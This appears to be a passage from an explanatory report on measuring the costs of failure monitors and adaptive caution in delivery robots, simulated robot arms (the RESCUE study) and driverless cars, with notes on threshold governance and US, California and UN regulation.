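| Whole hour | 36,000 | 3,600 (10%) | 3,600 (10%) |

Both robots meet the target exactly, but robot B is far more dangerous on the ice. Its circles are also larger than necessary on dry pavement, which makes it slower there.

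Ten seconds contain a hundred predictions but perhaps only three pedestrians, so one clumsy person can dominate the result. The engineers should therefore repeat each shift many times with different people and report the worst runs as well as the average.

### Comparison with a robot that never adapts

The adaptive robot has to do better than both a robot that never adapts and one that is always cautious. Suppose a test has 1,000 encounters, 100 of them on ice. Acting at normal speed leads to an error in 0.5% of encounters on dry pavement and 10% on ice, and pausing prevents every error. The adaptive robot needs 20 encounters to detect the ice and stays cautious for 50 encounters after the ice ends. It also pauses 30 times because of false alarms.

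| Robot | Errors | Pauses | Total cost | Total cost without any ice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never adapts | 14.5 | 0 | 725 | 250 |
| Always cautious | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adaptive | 6.1 | 160 | 465 | 272.5 |

With ice, adapting saves 260. Without ice, false alarms make the adaptive robot slightly worse than one that never adapts. Adapting is better on average only if a spell of ice like this one occurs in more than about 8% of blocks of 1,000 encounters. A test in which every run contains a shift therefore makes adaptation look better than it is, so engineers should weight the results by how often they expect each shift.

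### Was acting on the alarm better than carrying on?

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, October 2026) examined this question for alarms on simulated robot arms, using two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The arms attempted handling tasks 1,562 times and failed 262 times, always by running out of time after 220 steps.

During each attempt, the software saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every eight or ten steps. The researchers then restored saved states and tried two responses from each. The arm either carried on or first made a fixed recovery movement, in which it froze, let go of any object and backed away. They repeated each response at least four times with small random disturbances, for a total of 128,340 continuations. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

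In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 66 attempts failed. Only 14 of them had a recoverable state if the robot carried on, and 33 did if it made the recovery movement. In 32 failures, neither response led to a recoverable state, so even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have saved the attempt. But when the researchers added large disturbances to the arm's movements, the recovery movement reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one test, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another.

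They calculated the cost of a third response, stopping the attempt and resetting the scene. A reset costs 1, and a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. One monitor raises an alarm when the arm's hand has barely moved for some time. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail, and the monitor catches 121 of these an average of 87 steps before the time limit. Each catch saves 0.09, or about 11 in total. A false alarm wastes a reset and requires a new attempt, for a net loss of 1.24. The monitor can therefore afford about nine false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, or 1%. In general, the break-even rate is

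f* = p/(1 − p) × d × s/w,

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures the monitor catches, s the saving per catch and w the loss per false alarm.

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. Acting on its alarms added 0.08 resets per completed task, compared with never intervening. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than 2.0% to 3.3% to avoid an increase, depending on the model and the timing of the false alarms.

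The monitors did better on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but by total cost, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. One reason is that every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so counting the steps in a finished run separated failures from successes perfectly. A clock that stopped any attempt still running at step 168 added only 0.004 resets per task, far fewer than the monitor that watched the hand.

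The response to an alarm mattered as much as the alarm itself. Using the recovery movement instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor became clearly worthwhile in the main tests. Resets were worthwhile in three of six evaluations with the disturbed arm, which failed more often. The largest gain came where 34% of attempts failed.

These break-even rates are low because nothing broke in the simulator and a reset counted ten times as much as a typical attempt. The monitor still lost when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted an attempt as half a reset, but they did not test failures that damage something or hurt someone. Suppose 10 of the delivery robot's next 1,000 encounters would end in an error, and its alarm prevents five of them. If an error counts as 50 pauses, each prevented error saves 49 pauses, or 245 in total, so the alarm breaks even at 245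 false alarms among the other 990 encounters, or about 25%.

### The false-alarm rate on new runs

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set each alarm's threshold so that about 5% of the successful runs in one dataset would trigger the alarm. They then measured the false-alarm rate on runs they had not used to set the threshold. The rate was about 7% for the monitor that watched the hand, 26.5% for one that read OpenVLA-OFT's internal signals, and 2.3% for one based on disagreement among π0.5's outputs.

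The 5% target describes runs the engineers have already seen, but the robot will pause for alarms on new ones. The false-alarm rate on held-out runs is therefore the one to compare with the break-even rate. Even that rate can be too low if the held-out runs resemble the earlier ones. In *RESCUE*, the held-out runs for the simpler monitors were new attempts at variants of the same ten tasks, so the results don't show how many false alarms a new task would cause.

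As with the software agent's deletions, the engineers need about 300 successful held-out runs without a false alarm to support a rate below 1%.

### Why replayed runs can mislead

Replaying a recorded run takes little effort and puts every version of the software in the same situation. But a recording shows only what happened at the speed the robot was actually going. Suppose the robot met a group of schoolchildren at a corner. The new software would have slowed the robot two minutes earlier, so it would have reached the corner after the children had gone. The replay still includes the children and leaves out the people the slower robot would have met instead.

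A replay is therefore reliable only up to the point where the new software would have acted differently. It can show when the first alarm goes off and how large the circles are at that moment, but not whether slowing down prevents a collision or how long the robot takes to recover. The campus test of conformal decision theory, which used recorded pedestrians, had the same limitation.

*RESCUE* avoids this problem because everything in the simulator continues to respond after the robot changes its behaviour, but the restored state has to be exact. In all 3,000 checks, the arm's joints repeated their recorded movements perfectly. However, a stricter test showed that the robot's observations did not match the original run in some tasks with simulated sensor noise. The researchers corrected the fault and repeated the affected runs. Engineers should therefore check the robot's observations in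 a restored run as well as its movements.

### From the background to the street

In the background stage, the new software receives live sensor data and records what it would do while the old software drives. This reveals problems that recordings can miss, such as slow computation, missing outcomes or a new kind of scooter. The comparison is still valid only until the two versions would first act differently in each encounter. The engineers can save that moment and simulate what happens next with each version.

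When the new software first controls the robot, the robot can drive at the lower of the speeds chosen by the old and new software. Mistakes in the new software then mostly make the robot too cautious, so engineers can find false alarms at this stage but learn little about over-trust. After that, they can choose the software for each trip at random, so that easier days don't favor either version.

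Errors are rare, so comparing two software versions takes time. If the new software cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.25% of encounters, the engineers need about 9,400 encounters with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Near misses are more common and can indicate a difference sooner. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which summarises United Nations working papers on vehicle rules, the European Commission presented research based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In that research, a measure of the distance to the vehicle ahead rated a crash as riskier than normal driving about 88% of the time.

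### Checks by group and place

The engineers should calculate the six measures separately for groups such as children and wheelchair users, and for places such as crossings and narrow pavements. Over-caution can also affect some people more than others. If the robot spends most of its fallback time in one neighbourhood, people there will wait longer for their deliveries.

Small groups give uncertain results. With 100 independent outcomes and a true miss rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of three percentage points, so a result of 20% is strong evidence of a problem, but 13% is not. Checking many groups also produces false leads. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64%. The engineers should therefore repeat the check on new data before changing a group's threshold. If the possible harm is serious, they should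 slow the robot near that group in the meantime.

### Who may loosen a threshold

The robot should log every change to a threshold, with the time, place, old and new values, software version and the outcomes that led to the change. For a manual change, the log should also include who made it and why. Engineers can then run the logged outcomes through the update rule again. If the result differs from the logged threshold, the software has a fault or someone has changed the value without recording it.

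Loosening a threshold should be harder than tightening it. Any supervisor should be able to immediately make the robot more cautious, but lowering the minimum radius by more than the permitted 1 cm a week should require two engineers and results from held-out runs. Manual tightening should expire after a day or so unless an engineer renews it, because temporary precautions tend to stay in place, as Waymo's confirmation requests did.

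Remote helpers need limits as well, since a helper who tells a hesitating car to go is overriding its threshold for that decision. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that regulators should know what helpers can authorise, how the company logs those authorisations and how quickly it can withdraw that power. It also argues that manufacturers should demonstrate what a car does when its confidence drops.

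Regulators can also control how far a company loosens its limits. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes this approach for driverless vehicles that the agency exempts from ordinary vehicle standards. A company starts with limited operating terms, and NHTSA can expand them as the technology improves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can tighten a company's limits under rules approved in April 2026, which let it restrict fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

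### What regulators ask for

The United States does not yet have a federal performance test for driverless cars. NHTSA plans to assess "behavioral competencies" with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget website. The agenda scheduled the first request for public comment in October 2026. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (19 November 2026), which summarizes the agency's recent actions, does not mention such a request.

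Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, aims to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That schedule is tight, because the three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards would run beyond that date. NHTSA announced the consortium in July 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

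Tests of an adaptive system are hard to repeat because the result depends on what happened before the test. After an easy hour, for example, the delivery robot reacts much more slowly to ice. Testers therefore have to set the thresholds to known values before each run, and some runs should start from the values that a long calm period would produce.

In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved rules for driverless vehicles that require audited safety management, credible test environments, continuous monitoring and onboard data recorders (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, which is a company's documented argument that its system is safe. A company would therefore have to justify its own limits for measures such as detection delay. One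 version of the rules, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations will treat it as adopted unless more than a fifth of participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

Governments are already discussing changes. The United Kingdom has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment method. It has also suggested requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support is unavailable, as happened to Waymo's cars during the blackout.

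California requires companies to test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy their cars. In *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, Fredly (2026) reports that each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and that the company must also submit a safety case. Distance alone proves little about rare conditions. If one mile in 10,000 has a closed lane, a car will meet only about five in 50,000 miles. Even if it completes those miles without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

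California's reporting rules cover both kinds of failure. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, but they no longer have to report every time a test driver switches off the automated system. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that those reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful safety insights. The requirement could also have discouraged cautious drivers from taking over, since each intervention added to the company's count.

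The US standard for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars tests for both over-trust and over-caution. It requires cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians, and it includes tests to limit false activations, according to Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving most manufacturers two more years to comply because current systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have also complained of false activations triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve.
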